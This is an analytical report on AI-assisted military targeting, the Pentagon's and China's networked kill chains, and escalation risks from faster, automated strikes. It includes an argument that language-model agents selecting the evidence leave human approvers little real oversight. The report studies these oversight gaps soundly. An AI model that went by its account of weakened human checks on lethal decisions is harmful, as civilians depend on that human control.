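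A review done in peacetime can also go out of date, as happened with the school in Minab. Rechecking each of the 900 prepared targets for ten minutes would add 150 hours of work, or 15 hours for each of the ten teams. An attacker who chooses the date can do this work before the first strike, but a country that has just been attacked may have to do it while new targets are arriving.

Having enough time does not guarantee a thorough review. Israeli officers said they spent about 20 seconds on a name from Lavender, though commanders could have required more time. In a fictional story by Airwars, an analyst with three minutes skips part of the evidence and confirms the software's rating. The story illustrates the danger but is not evidence of how often it happens.

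### Saying no, and what follows a mistake

The rules of engagement allowed the Patriot crew to fire in self-defence. They could also have waited, but their training discouraged it. Formal authority to refuse does little if an officer expects commanders to treat hesitation as failure.

People whose job is to raise objections can make it easier to reject a target. Before the Minab strike, the Pentagon had cut most of its civilian-harm staff, leaving fewer people to ask for another look at a target. According to the officers, the army had approved the use of Lavender's lists in advance. A reviewer who wanted to reject a name would therefore have had to justify the exception.

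What officers learn about the results of one decision can also affect the next. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action. This should make officers cautious about approving strikes, but war can have the opposite effect. An officer who refuses to strike a launcher may hear within an hour that it has hit a barracks. An officer who approves an attack on a truck full of drainpipes may never learn of the mistake, because the assessment records a destroyed vehicle.

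After the Tornado incident, an American investigation concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Punishing the crew for following their training would have done little for the next crew, because other people controlled the training, the software and the transponders. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that the known transponder problem had never won enough support for a lasting fix. Evidently, repeated failures in exercises had too few consequences for the people who could fix it.

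### When software selects the evidence

An AI agent can leave an officer little to decide, even when the officer has plenty of time and full authority. Here, an agent means a language model connected to other software, such as databases and sensor controls. It makes a plan, carries out a step, examines the result and repeats until it marks the task complete. Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that such agents are incompatible with meaningful human judgement when armed forces use them to fuse data and analyse intelligence for lethal strikes.

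Suppose a commander tells an agent to find which of 20 trucks carries a missile launcher. The agent breaks the order into smaller tasks and reprioritizes them as new reports arrive. It decides which drone to redirect and whether two conflicting reports describe the same truck. It may also accept a weaker match today because its records show that tree shade made a launcher look darker last week. It can decide when the evidence is good enough to show to a person. Older systems may do some of this, but under conditions that people set in advance.

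Davidovic argues that human judgement, whether people want it for safety, responsibility or something else, should at least help explain why one target was struck and not another. That explanation depends mostly on the mission's purpose and the evidence about each target. If an agent interprets the purpose and selects the evidence, the officer who approves the strike at the end contributes little to the explanation.

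She compares the officer to a prosecutor. The police tell the prosecutor that a suspect was near the scene and owns the same type of gun as the killer, but they leave out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor brings a charge in good faith. One would attribute the mistake to the missing video, not to the prosecutor's signature.

Designers and testers exercise judgement before anyone uses the system, but Davidovic argues that their intentions are too remote to explain a particular strike once an agent has been setting its own tasks. She adds that people could supervise the agent as it works, but it processes so much data that they would need another AI system to follow it. They would then be judging whether the agents were working properly rather than whether the truck is a launcher.

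The comparison with the prosecutor is persuasive when the officer sees only a summary, but less so when the officer can open the original files, has time to read them and can ask a second source. Human staff also choose what a commander sees, and at Minab an old database entry largely determined the outcome, with no agent known to be involved. Agents could worsen the problem by making many more such choices, faster than anyone could question them. But Davidovic's conclusion holds only to the extent that approvers cannot recover the evidence an agent left out.

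It is also unclear how widely armed forces use agents in this way. Davidovic says there is no public evidence that Anduril's Lattice, her main example of data-fusion software, relies on a language-model agent. She infers from their usefulness and from official plans that such agents are coming. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 promotes agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A contest announced that month offers $100 million in prizes for software that lets people direct unmanned vehicles in plain language.

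### What software could add to the review

Software could also give the approver a better case to judge. A person with 14 minutes for a target cannot read every report from the past ten years, but a program could search them for reasons not to strike, such as a note that walls now separate a building from a military base. In Davidovic's comparison, the program would be like a police officer who looks for the alibi video and puts it at the top of the file.

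Software could also direct people's time to doubtful cases. If it classed 800 of the 1,000 targets as straightforward, ten teams could spend 72 minutes on each of the remaining 200, instead of 14 minutes on every target. In a fact-checking study by Agarwal and colleagues, the best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave the uncertain ones to people, who could see the AI's prediction.

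Strikes are a much harder case because they can't be corrected afterward like a label on an article. If 1% of the 800 straightforward targets were wrong, eight mistakes would pass without a careful look. Old data can also lead software to assign high confidence to a wrong answer. If a school had one clear but outdated record listing it as a naval building, the software might class it as a target that needs no further attention.

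Software can also record what it showed, what the officer opened and how long the officer looked. A conversation across a desk usually leaves no such record. Complete logs of an agent's work may still be too long for anyone to read during an operation, but investigators could use them afterwards.

Removing the software would not restore a reliable human check. The crew of the USS Vincennes overlooked a correct altitude reading from Aegis. Kahn and colleagues cite the case as one in which people rejected a correct identification by the machine, but Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft. A fair test would compare equally skilled officers with and without the software, on the same targets and with the same deadline.

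### Remedies and how well people have tested them

The evidence for the main proposals varies a great deal.

| Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Showing the software's uncertainty | Experiments, with mixed results |
| An independent second source | The Tornado inquiry |
| A forced delay for some targets | The Tornado inquiry's reconstruction |
| Planted errors | Experiments show that they can measure checking, not that they improve it |
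| Logs of rejections | Not part of these experiments |
| Authority to slow the tempo | Not part of these experiments |

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still being tested. The public sample in the same study made almost no distinction. Training may therefore help people use information about reliability, though the drop in effort among fact-checkers shows that a confident display can also discourage checking. A confidence percentage beside a target is useful only if the software is right about that often and the figure reflects the age of the data. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the best designs made people verify the output themselves, while oversimplified or very demanding explanations could increase misplaced trust.

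An independent source of information would probably have saved the Tornado. The British inquiry concluded that a reply from the aircraft's encrypted transponder would have prevented the attack, and that access to the wider air picture would have made the missile crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. Armed forces have to test such a source under realistic conditions, because crews may come to rely on one that often fails. When the target is a building, the second source could be a new image that analysts examine without seeing how the building was labelled before.

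A mandatory delay works best for targets that will still be there tomorrow. If 50 of the 1,000 targets were buildings near homes or schools, a commander could delay each of those strikes for two hours while the other 950 went ahead. A delay might also have saved the Tornado, but a crew that waits when the missile is real may die. In such cases, designers can do more beforehand. The British inquiry said that Patriot's criteria for identifying missiles should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

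Supervisors can test reviewers by planting false cases and seeing whether they catch them. The aircraft experiments used this method. After the 2003 shootings, a Defense Science Board recommendation quoted by Hawley applied the same idea to exercises, calling for Patriot training with "unbriefed surprises". Adding 20 false cases to 1,000 targets would increase the workload by 2%. If an officer caught 18 of the 20, their true detection rate would probably be between 68% and 99%. If they caught four, it would probably be between 6% and 44%. The software would have to make it impossible to send a planted target to a weapon, so exercises are the safest place to start.

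Planted errors would also make logs of rejections easier to interpret. If an officer who rejects only 1% of recommendations misses most of the planted errors, the low rate probably reflects careless checking rather than excellent software. A useful log would record the reason for each rejection and whether a later review agreed, so that rejecting targets at random would not count as good performance.

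Commanders also need the authority to act on such results during an operation. Halving the pace from 1,000 targets a day to 500 would give each of ten teams 29 minutes per target instead of 14, though some targets would escape and others might fire first. A commander could decide before the war what would trigger a slowdown, such as teams missing more planted errors or someone discovering that a database is out of date. Officers would then not have to argue for a slower pace during an attack, when the pressure to continue is greatest.

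## American and Chinese plans for a war between major powers

In a war over Taiwan, American and Chinese forces would often shoot at ships far beyond the horizon. A cruise missile flying at 900 km/h takes about three hours to reach a target 2,800 km away, and in that time a ship sailing at 30 knots can move about 170 km. Someone has to keep tracking the ship and sending its position to the missile. A faster missile gives the ship less time to move, but the launch crew still needs a distant sensor to aim it. A defender who cannot stop the missile may save the ship by blinding a satellite or breaking a radio link.

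Both militaries plan around that weakness. *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (Department of War, 2025), the Pentagon's annual report to Congress, predicts early Chinese cyberattacks on the American military's sensors, communications, command systems and supply hubs. American planners want a network that can lose many of its parts and still connect a sensor to a weapon. The side whose network survives the first days could keep aiming at moving targets, while the other might have plenty of missiles but be able to aim them only at ports, airfields and other fixed sites.

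### Linking the American services since 2019

In 2019 the Pentagon set out a concept for connecting its forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. It added allies in 2023 and renamed the concept Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2). *Defense Command and Control*, an April 2025 audit by the Government Accountability Office, describes the "swivel chair" work that CJADC2 is meant to replace, in which analysts read data from several systems and type it into another.

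Each military department runs its own project. The Air Force has the Advanced Battle Management System, which GAO's *Battle Management* (2023) describes as a secure communications network for sharing data from the field. The Navy has Project Overmatch and the Army has Project Convergence. Indo-Pacific Command, which would direct a war with China, has worked with Pentagon engineers on the Joint Fires Network. The network gives commanders a shared, continuously updated picture of targets and lets them plan strikes across services and with allies.

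Army leaders said that the first Project Convergence exercise, in 2020, cut the time between detecting a target and firing on it from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. CENTCOM told GAO that data-sharing tools from a Pentagon experiment let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours. CENTCOM made that claim at least ten months before the war with Iran, so the tenfold increase that CSIS reports for the war may repeat the earlier estimate rather than reflect a new measurement.

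The 18th Airborne Corps, which runs the Scarlet Dragon exercises, processed 55 targets a day during one real operation. Its officials believe AI could raise this to 5,000 a day, or one every 17 seconds. All these claims concern speed or volume when the network is working, and none shows how much of the gain would remain if the network were jammed.

### What the auditors found

The Pentagon first promoted CJADC2 as connecting every sensor to every shooter. A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely regard this idea as unrealistic and unhelpful. Later briefings described CJADC2 as having no single end state, which makes it hard to tell how much work remains. In October 2024 the team in charge listed 12 functions that its systems should perform, including tracking targets persistently and sharing data with allies. Auditors welcomed the list but found no framework for guiding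 spending towards it or measuring progress.

Officials at several of the 11 combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations, could not explain how their projects contributed to CJADC2. The audit lists separate data projects at eight of the commands. Some duplication is useful because one failure won't stop every command. But if eight systems each need a custom connection to every other, engineers must build and maintain 28 connections. A common standard would reduce this to one connection per system.

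Units also repeated one another's work because the Pentagon did not share the lessons of its experiments widely. Officials named overclassification as a major cause of delay, but the CJADC2 team has no authority over it. And if Australia and Japan each share data with the United States but have no agreement with each other, American officers can't put both on the same network.

The Pentagon accepted two of the three recommendations in full. It partly accepted the one on a framework, arguing that its process for reviewing related programmes together would eventually show whether investments matched the goals. In July 2025 the DoD Office of Inspector General published *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD's Implementation* (2025), which examined how well the Pentagon had modernised information sharing with allies. The public notice of the evaluation includes no findings, so it does not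 show whether the problem has eased.

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that MSS become a "program of record", a formally approved purchase with its own place in the budget. According to CSIS, he cited MSS's importance to CJADC2 and asked for options for a permanent CJADC2 programme office. The Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for MSS and the Joint Fires Network for fiscal year 2027, compared with $1.4 billion for all CJADC2 activities two years earlier.

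Putting more commands on one platform would reduce the duplication but increase the Pentagon's dependence on Palantir. Officials had already told GAO they feared becoming locked in to a single software supplier. After the dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said the department had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor and never would be again. He meant language models, but the same reasoning applies to the platform that runs them.

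### From Replicator to a command for autonomous warfare

A network also needs enough weapons to keep fighting after losses. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap, expendable autonomous systems within two years to keep pace with China. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that officials insisted humans would always be in control, but experts expected faster data processing to push people into supervisory roles.

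The programme fell short. Newsmax's *New Unit to Speed Pentagon's AI Weapons Effort* (2025), which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal, describes software that often failed to identify targets or coordinate groups of vehicles in field exercises. Some of the drones were unfinished or only concepts when officials chose them. The Switchblade 600, an attack drone the Pentagon bought in quantity, cost about $100,000 apiece and struggled against electronic warfare. A Pentagon analysis found that many of the systems would be vulnerable to the jamming of GPS and communications that planners expect in the Pacific. Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, defended the programme as imperfect but worthwhile.

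The work has moved between organizations repeatedly since then. In 2025 it went to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, under Special Operations Command. In mid-2026 a new office for unmanned systems took over that group. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, along with Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to prepare for the command (Army Times, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026). He wants a "high-low mix" of sophisticated weapons and large numbers of cheap ones.

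The project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, set deadlines for the Autonomous Warfare Command in a memo dated 30 November. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) made the memo public two days later. The Pentagon is to consult Congress on the command's powers by the end of December and send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The command should reach an initial operating capability by 1 October 2027.

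Accounts differ on whether Congress has to approve the new combatant command. Vincent writes that creating one requires legislation. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that existing law lets the president create one and notify Congress, as Donald Trump did with Space Command in 2019, but that the planned budget and purchasing powers may need new legislation. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command with narrower purchasing powers.

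MeriTalk reports that West and Strasiser promise the Pentagon will use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to buy in quantity. This is a better test than a contractor's demonstration, but combat against a weak opponent could favour the wrong drones. A model that depends on GPS might perform very well where the signal is clear and fail near Taiwan, so the exercises need to include heavy jamming. The letter setting out the tests gave no start date for operational testing.

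### Chinese ideas about fighting a system

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, calls a war between networks "systems confrontation". Two opposing systems of sensors, headquarters, weapons and supply fight each other, and an army can win by making the enemy's system stop working without destroying most of its forces. A 2018 RAND report by Jeffrey Engstrom found that Chinese military writers recommend four kinds of attack: on the flow of information, on essential functions such as command and reconnaissance, on the physical nodes that perform them, and on the system's timing. Attacks on timing would disrupt the enemy's kill chain, which these writers call reconnaissance, control, attack and evaluation.

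Multi-domain precision warfare applies this theory to operations. Chinese writers began calling it the PLA's "core operational concept" in 2021, according to the Department of War. A network of sensors and command systems would find weak points in the American force, and a centralised command would quickly attack them with a combination of missiles, aircraft, cyber operations and other means. AI would help staff sort the data.

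The third idea, "intelligentized" warfare, is a prediction about how AI will change war. In the official English translation of its 2019 defence white paper, China said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon" and admitted that the PLA lagged far behind the world's leading militaries. By 2022 the Communist Party's congress was telling the armed forces to study the patterns of such warfare. California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military* relays the Pentagon's view that China is still developing the concepts and capabilities it would need.

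### How far each side has got

A concept in a manual shows what an army wants to do, purchases show what it is spending money on, and exercises show what it can do under conditions it controls. Only the last row of the table concerns a real opponent.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | CJADC2: connect the services and allies | Multi-domain precision warfare under centralised command |
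| Procurement | MSS and the Joint Fires Network; Replicator drones late | More than 500 reconnaissance satellites; jammers and anti-satellite lasers |
| Exercises | Regular data-sharing experiments on live networks | Joint operations around Taiwan; AI target recognition in 2026 |
| Proven ability | MSS in the war with Iran | No combat test of the current force; successful intrusions into American networks |

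Satellites are among China's most important purchases for a long-range kill chain. The US Defense Intelligence Agency counted more than 510 Chinese reconnaissance satellites in July 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *DIA says China could field orbital directed-energy weapons*. The agency says those in low orbit can photograph any point on Earth within 30 minutes. A ship at 30 knots covers 28 km in that time, so a single photograph is not enough to guide a missile to it. A radar satellite that China launched in 2023 continuously observes much of the region and could help track ships between photographs.

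It is hard to infer a trend from the satellite counts because the Department of War's figures are inconsistent. It reports more than 359 reconnaissance satellites in January 2024 and 67 launched that year, which would make about 426, but elsewhere it puts the total after those launches at more than 500. The counts may use different definitions, since many of the satellites are nominally civilian or commercial.

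The congressional US-China commission reported in November 2026 that Chinese exercises that year had used AI to recognise targets and assign weapons to them, according to SANA, the Syrian state news agency. The commission also cited procurement documents in which the PLA sought advanced Nvidia chips. Chinese researchers, however, see a shortage of realistic and varied data as an obstacle to training unmanned systems. Russian data from the war in Ukraine could fill part of that gap, but land imagery, such as pictures of tanks in snow, would be of limited use for training systems to find ships at sea.

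In two large exercises around Taiwan in 2024, Joint Sword A and B, one Chinese headquarters practised directing several services together, and the first exercise also included the coast guard. The PLA also maintains opposing units that imitate American equipment and tactics. This is serious preparation, but China has not fought a war for decades. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) takes its title from a Chinese expression for the complacency of an army without recent combat. It assesses the PLA's readiness through interviews with naval, air and army operators from the United States, Taiwan and other places who had encountered Chinese forces. Such encounters can show how well a crew handles its ship, but not whether its headquarters could keep directing the ship after losing a satellite link.

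Corruption is another reason for doubt. According to the Department of War, eight of the 42 military members elected to the party's Central Committee in 2022 had lost their posts or come under investigation. One of the PLA's most senior generals had complained of poor equipment and false reports to the leadership before he too fell under suspicion. A commander who receives false readiness reports may assign targets to missiles that don't work. But the department also finds that the PLA has kept making progress, and thinks the purges could improve it in the long run.

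Cyber operations are the part of the Chinese plan with the most evidence from real operations rather than exercises. The Pentagon attributes the intrusions into American critical infrastructure known as Volt Typhoon to state-sponsored Chinese hackers. The intrusions show that the hackers can gain access and stay hidden, but China might still be unable to cut off power or communications at the right moment, because cyber effects are hard to time.

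### Why success against Iran may not carry over

The United States used MSS against Iran under conditions that it could not count on near Taiwan. It chose when to start, its satellites were largely beyond Iran's reach, and earlier attacks had weakened Iran's air defences. Even so, Iran damaged radars, satellite terminals, tankers and a radar aircraft at American bases. The Department of War judges that Chinese strikes would probably be effective out to 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles from the mainland, a range that includes American bases in Japan and on Guam.

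China can also attack the network's satellites, which Iran could not easily reach. It destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile in 2007 and has since deployed lasers that can disrupt or damage satellites in low orbit. According to The Vanguard USA, the Defense Intelligence Agency reports that the PLA routinely practises jamming satellite links. A missile attack would create debris that could also hit Chinese satellites, so China has good reason to start with jamming.

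Incompatible data would be a greater problem in a Pacific war because more services and allies would have to share it. CENTCOM had years to connect its sources in one region before it attacked Iran. A Japanese radar, an Australian aircraft and an American ship might detect the same target, but their operators might lack the technical means or permission to combine their reports before the target moved.

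Faster targeting also uses up munitions faster. Seth Jones reported in 2023 that in CSIS war games of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, the United States typically fired more than 5,000 long-range missiles in three weeks and ran out of its main long-range anti-ship missile in less than a week. If the 18th Airborne Corps reached its hoped-for 5,000 targets a day, and each took one missile, it would find enough targets in one day to use about as many missiles as the United States fired in those three weeks. Over Iran, aircraft could get close enough to drop bombs, which are far more plentiful, but Chinese air defences would make that much more dangerous.

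The results of war games depend on their assumptions. Production may have risen since 2023, but the war with Iran also drew on American stocks. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* cites a Washington consultancy's finding that China now spends more each year on military equipment than the United States. Spending affects how quickly each side could replace its losses, but it does not show how many missiles either has in storage.

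Despite these objections, planners could still use MSS in a war with China to choose which targets justify using a scarce missile, and a ranking that saves missiles may be more useful than one that saves time. But because of them, the number of targets struck in Iran is a poor guide to how many targets American forces could strike in such a war.

### What happens when the links fail

Planners on both sides want to spread their networks across more nodes so that losing any one node doesn't stop the network. The U.S. Air Force wants to direct operations from many dispersed locations. China is building two large communications constellations in low orbit, which had 177 and 238 satellites in July 2026, according to The Vanguard USA.

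The arithmetic favours this approach. Suppose that attacks leave each of a chain's five links with a 60% chance of working.

| Independent ways to make each link | Chance that the whole chain works |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 42% |
| 3 | 72% |
| 4 | 88% |

But dispersed units still need to communicate, and an enemy can locate them by their transmissions.

Processing data on board reduces how much a drone must transmit. A drone that sends video might use four million bits a second. If its software reports only an object's type, position and time, each report might take 4,000 bits, so the link could carry 1,000 reports in place of one second of video. Short transmissions are also harder to detect. But an officer who receives the label "landing ship" without the picture has no independent way to check it, so approving the strike means trusting the software.

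Suppose a force sends drones into a strait that holds 40 landing ships and 200 merchant vessels. Their software recognises 90% of the landing ships and mistakes 5% of the merchant vessels for them. It would flag 46 vessels, ten of them (22%) civilian. An officer could reject most of the ten if the link to the drones carried good pictures, but few if it carried only the software's labels. If the link fails completely, the drones can turn back, wait or, under conditions that people set before launch, attack whatever their software has flagged.

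A ship's captain who loses contact with headquarters can still look at the evidence and decide, so the decision does not always pass to a machine. The functions that GAO lists for CJADC2 include passing rules of engagement to subordinates and giving them orders that state the aim but let them choose the method. The PLA's emphasis on centralised command and political loyalty may make it less willing to give junior officers that freedom. This could make software that follows preset rules more attractive to its leaders.

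A drone has no captain, however, and both countries are buying drones partly because they can risk losing them in places too dangerous for crews, where links are also most likely to fail. Commanders can limit the risk by sending drones only into areas without civilian shipping, or by ordering them to turn back when they lose contact. But if drones turn back whenever the link fails, the enemy can stop the attack with a jammer, so a force short of other weapons will be tempted to let them continue.

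## How faster targeting could make a crisis escalate

A drone that keeps attacking after its radio link fails may continue even after its government has decided to stop. A conflict escalates when its intensity or scope grows past a point that at least one side considers important. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) uses a RAND classification of three kinds of escalation. In deliberate escalation, a government crosses the threshold on purpose. In inadvertent escalation, it acts on purpose but does not realise that its opponent will see the act as crossing a threshold. Accidental escalation comes from events that nobody intended, such as a technical failure or a mistaken identification.

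Writers on military AI offer four main arguments that faster and more automated targeting could lead to escalation. Each rests on different premises, so one can be wrong without the others being wrong.

### Less time for leaders to consult

A missile flying at one kilometre a second reaches an air base 300 km away in five minutes. If detecting it takes one minute and sending out an order takes two, the defender's leaders have two minutes to decide what to do. They can't call an ally or the opponent, or wait for another report.

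Faster targeting can cause escalation only if attacks arrive with little warning, leaders lose something important by waiting until an attack is over, and people choose escalation more often when rushed than when they have time to think. CNAS (2021), a Washington research centre, describes an extreme version that Chinese scholars call a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans call "hyperwar". In this scenario, combat becomes too fast for people to follow, governments hand control to machines, and nobody can easily manage the escalation or end the war.

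Faster warning software can also give the defender's leaders back some of the time they lose to the attacker's targeting software. If the defender detects the missile in five seconds instead of a minute, its leaders have almost three minutes to decide.

### An advantage for whoever strikes the other's network first

American and Chinese planners both expect early attacks on the networks that connect sensors to weapons. Such attacks make a crisis more dangerous if they would cripple the victim's ability to hit back, the victim could not repair the damage in time, and each government thinks the other may be about to strike. A government that would prefer peace might then attack first because it fears the other will.

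Suppose a government rates the harm it would suffer at 0 in peace, 20 in a war where it strikes first, and 100 in a war where the enemy strikes first. If the chance that the enemy is about to strike is *p*, the expected harm from waiting is 100*p*, so striking first is less harmful whenever *p* is above 20%. Backup sensors and links that reduced the harm of being struck first from 100 to 40 would raise that threshold to 50%. The example uses invented numbers and leaves out law, allies and morality, but it shows why a fragile network is dangerous for both sides: its owner has more reason to strike first.

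### Automated systems that react to each other

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell almost 1,000 points below the previous day's close, about 9%, and lost some 600 of those points in five minutes. It soon recovered most of the loss. American regulators traced much of this "flash crash" to a program that was selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, without regard to price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another, at one point trading 27,000 in 14 seconds while their combined holdings barely changed. The exchange's computers then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Experts have disputed how much the sale mattered.

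CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear of a "flash war", the military equivalent of a flash crash. For that to happen, weapons on both sides would need permission to attack without fresh approval, they would have to respond to the other side's reaction as a new provocation, and each reply would have to be stronger than the last. If each were 1.2 times as strong as the one before, the twentieth would be about 38 times as strong as the first attack. At ten seconds per reply, that would take a little over three minutes. If each reply were only 0.8 times as strong as the one before, the exchange would die down, and the twentieth reply would have about 1% of the first attack's strength.

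The comparison with the stock market makes war look safer in one way, because most weapons can't strike back and forth as fast as computers trade. Missiles take minutes to fly and launchers run out, though jamming, cyber operations and air defence come closer to that speed. The comparison also makes war look more dangerous, because nobody can pause both sides or undo a strike. An exchange can halt all its traders at once, and American exchanges later cancelled many of the trades made at absurd prices.

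### Uncertainty over whether an act was ordered

An autonomous drone that strikes a border post might be following an order or might have malfunctioned. The victim may be unable to tell which, and may not believe the owner's explanation. If the victim retaliates as though the strike were deliberate, a malfunction could lead to war.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, relay a warning from the researcher Chris Meserole that an accident involving a military AI system would be extremely hard to de-escalate. Governments usually clear up misunderstandings by offering evidence until both sides accept an explanation. But the system's owner may not know why it failed or be able to promise that it won't fail again. A government that did order an attack could also blame the software, which makes honest explanations harder to believe.

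In March 2022, India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody. India acknowledged the launch two days later and at first blamed a technical malfunction. It later dismissed three officers for departing from procedure. Pakistan protested but did not retaliate. It might have reacted differently if the missile had killed people or arrived during a crisis.

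### Reasons to expect less escalation

Better information can stop a false alarm before anyone acts on it. Hayden, Abel and colleagues (2020) argue that AI could strengthen deterrence in space conflicts by assessing threats faster and more accurately. A second sensor helps only if its errors are independent of the first sensor's and its data arrives before commanders must decide how to respond.

In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, declared a false alarm. As Fujimoto and Benz recount, the satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missiles. Faster sensors alone would have delivered the false alarm sooner, but Petrov needed time to doubt it and the freedom to depart from procedure.

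Losing a drone may also create less pressure to retaliate than losing a crew. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump approved strikes and then called them off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But governments may send drones into places where they would not risk a pilot, so there might be many more incidents, even though each would be less dangerous.

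Political leaders can also wait even when their weapons are fast. A government whose forces would survive an attack can absorb a strike, investigate it and respond a week later. This reply to the argument about consultation time is the most persuasive of the three when a strike is limited, but it is weaker if leaders believe that the next missile will kill them or destroy their means of retaliation.

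### India and Pakistan in May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. India waited 15 days before striking nine sites that it called terrorist infrastructure. The two nuclear powers fought from 7 to 10 May, and both spread false information. *Four Days in May* (2025), Christopher Clary's early reconstruction published by the Stimson Center, checks their claims against debris, videos and satellite images.

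The air battle on the first night is the best-known example of an integrated kill chain in the fighting. Four Pakistani officials told Reuters that Pakistan had linked sensors in the air, on land and in space, according to RNZ (2025). Two of them said a Pakistani system called Data Link 17 connected Chinese equipment to other hardware, including a Swedish-made surveillance plane. Chinese-made J-10 fighters could receive the plane's radar picture while keeping their own radars off, which made them harder to detect. Pakistan's military did not comment. An Indian general said China had also supplied live information, but Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, notes that he gave no evidence and that Pakistan denies it.

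Analyst Michael Dahm, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Biggest News from India-Pakistan Air Battle*, thought the battle's outcome might mainly reflect how well each side had integrated its systems. The Indian government's Press Information Bureau similarly credits an automated command system with coordinating India's defences in real time.

| Part of the chain | Well supported | Claimed or disputed |
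|---|---|---|
| Sensors and data links | India attacked Pakistani air defence radars | Data Link 17's role; live Chinese information |
| Aircraft and air-to-air missiles | Pakistan fired Chinese PL-15 missiles; India probably lost several aircraft | Pakistan's claim of six Indian jets; which weapon hit them |
| Missiles against bases | Indian strikes damaged several Pakistani air bases; Pakistan fired short-range ballistic missiles | Pakistan's claim of major damage at Indian bases |
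| Drones | Both sides used them to attack | Number and purpose of Pakistan's early drone attacks |
| Cyber operations | No documented link to a particular strike | Reports of cyber-attacks, without details |

Clary found supporting evidence for the loss of up to four Indian aircraft. Those losses would not establish that the data link was decisive, because surface-to-air missiles or friendly fire could have caused some of them.

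The fighting best supports the argument about networks. On 7 May, India left Pakistan's air defences alone to show restraint, which may have contributed to India's losses. On 8 and 9 May, it attacked air defence radars with drones. Early on 10 May, it struck at least 11 sites, and Pakistan's defences, which the drone strikes may have weakened, largely failed to stop the attack. India's restraint on the first night shows that the advantage of striking a network did not start the fighting, but Indian planners now have a reason to attack air defences first in any future conflict.

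Leaders had more time than the argument about consultation assumes. India waited 15 days before striking, and the main rounds of long-range strikes then came roughly a night apart. The most dangerous moment was probably the strike on Nur Khan air base, which is close to the organisation that plans Pakistan's nuclear operations. McClafferty warns that Pakistan could have read the strike as a threat to its nuclear command, whatever India intended.

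There is no public evidence that automated weapons on one side have set off those on the other without human decisions. India's air defences limited the damage by shooting down many drones, which may have reduced the pressure to retaliate. But using drones did not keep the conflict small. An Indian air marshal cited Pakistan's "relentless" drone attacks to explain India's strikes of 10 May, although the drones had done little visible damage.

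It was also unclear who had done what. Pakistan's military denied carrying out the drone attacks of the first two nights, so many Pakistanis saw India's retaliation as new aggression. No malfunction was involved, but the effect was much the same, because both sides could believe they were only responding. McClafferty interviewed 30 experts and former diplomats and officers from the two countries and concluded that the escalation was mainly deliberate. Accidental and inadvertent escalation remained risks but did not occur. Interviews are good evidence of how people saw the crisis, but less reliable evidence of what commanders saw on their screens at the time.

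American diplomacy and a military hotline helped end the fighting. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke to Pakistan's army chief on the morning of 10 May, and later to India's foreign minister. At 9.15 a.m. Indian time, Pakistan's head of military operations called his Indian counterpart, who did not pick up. India said he was in a meeting, but Clary thinks the government was probably deciding what he should say. The two officers spoke at 1.15 p.m. and agreed a ceasefire at 3.30 p.m., more than six hours after the first call. Both governments had weapons that could strike within minutes, but they held off from another major round of attacks while they talked.

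The next crisis involving India may move faster. India upgraded its air defence network in 2026 to shorten the time between detecting a target and attacking it, according to the Indian newspaper The Tribune.

### A wargame with automated forces

RAND tested some of these ideas in a wargame described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. Players commanded crewed and uncrewed forces in a conventional conflict and could choose how much autonomy to give their systems. They used these settings to signal resolve, as a government might by putting its troops on alert.

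The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The report also concludes that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate. A player who gives a weapon more autonomy as a warning may therefore also make the weapon less likely to recognise that the other side is backing down.

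RAND calls the report exploratory. One wargame can reveal a sequence of events that planners had overlooked, but it can't show how likely that sequence is. The players also knew that nobody would die, and the game's designers decided how the automated forces behaved.

### Language models playing governments

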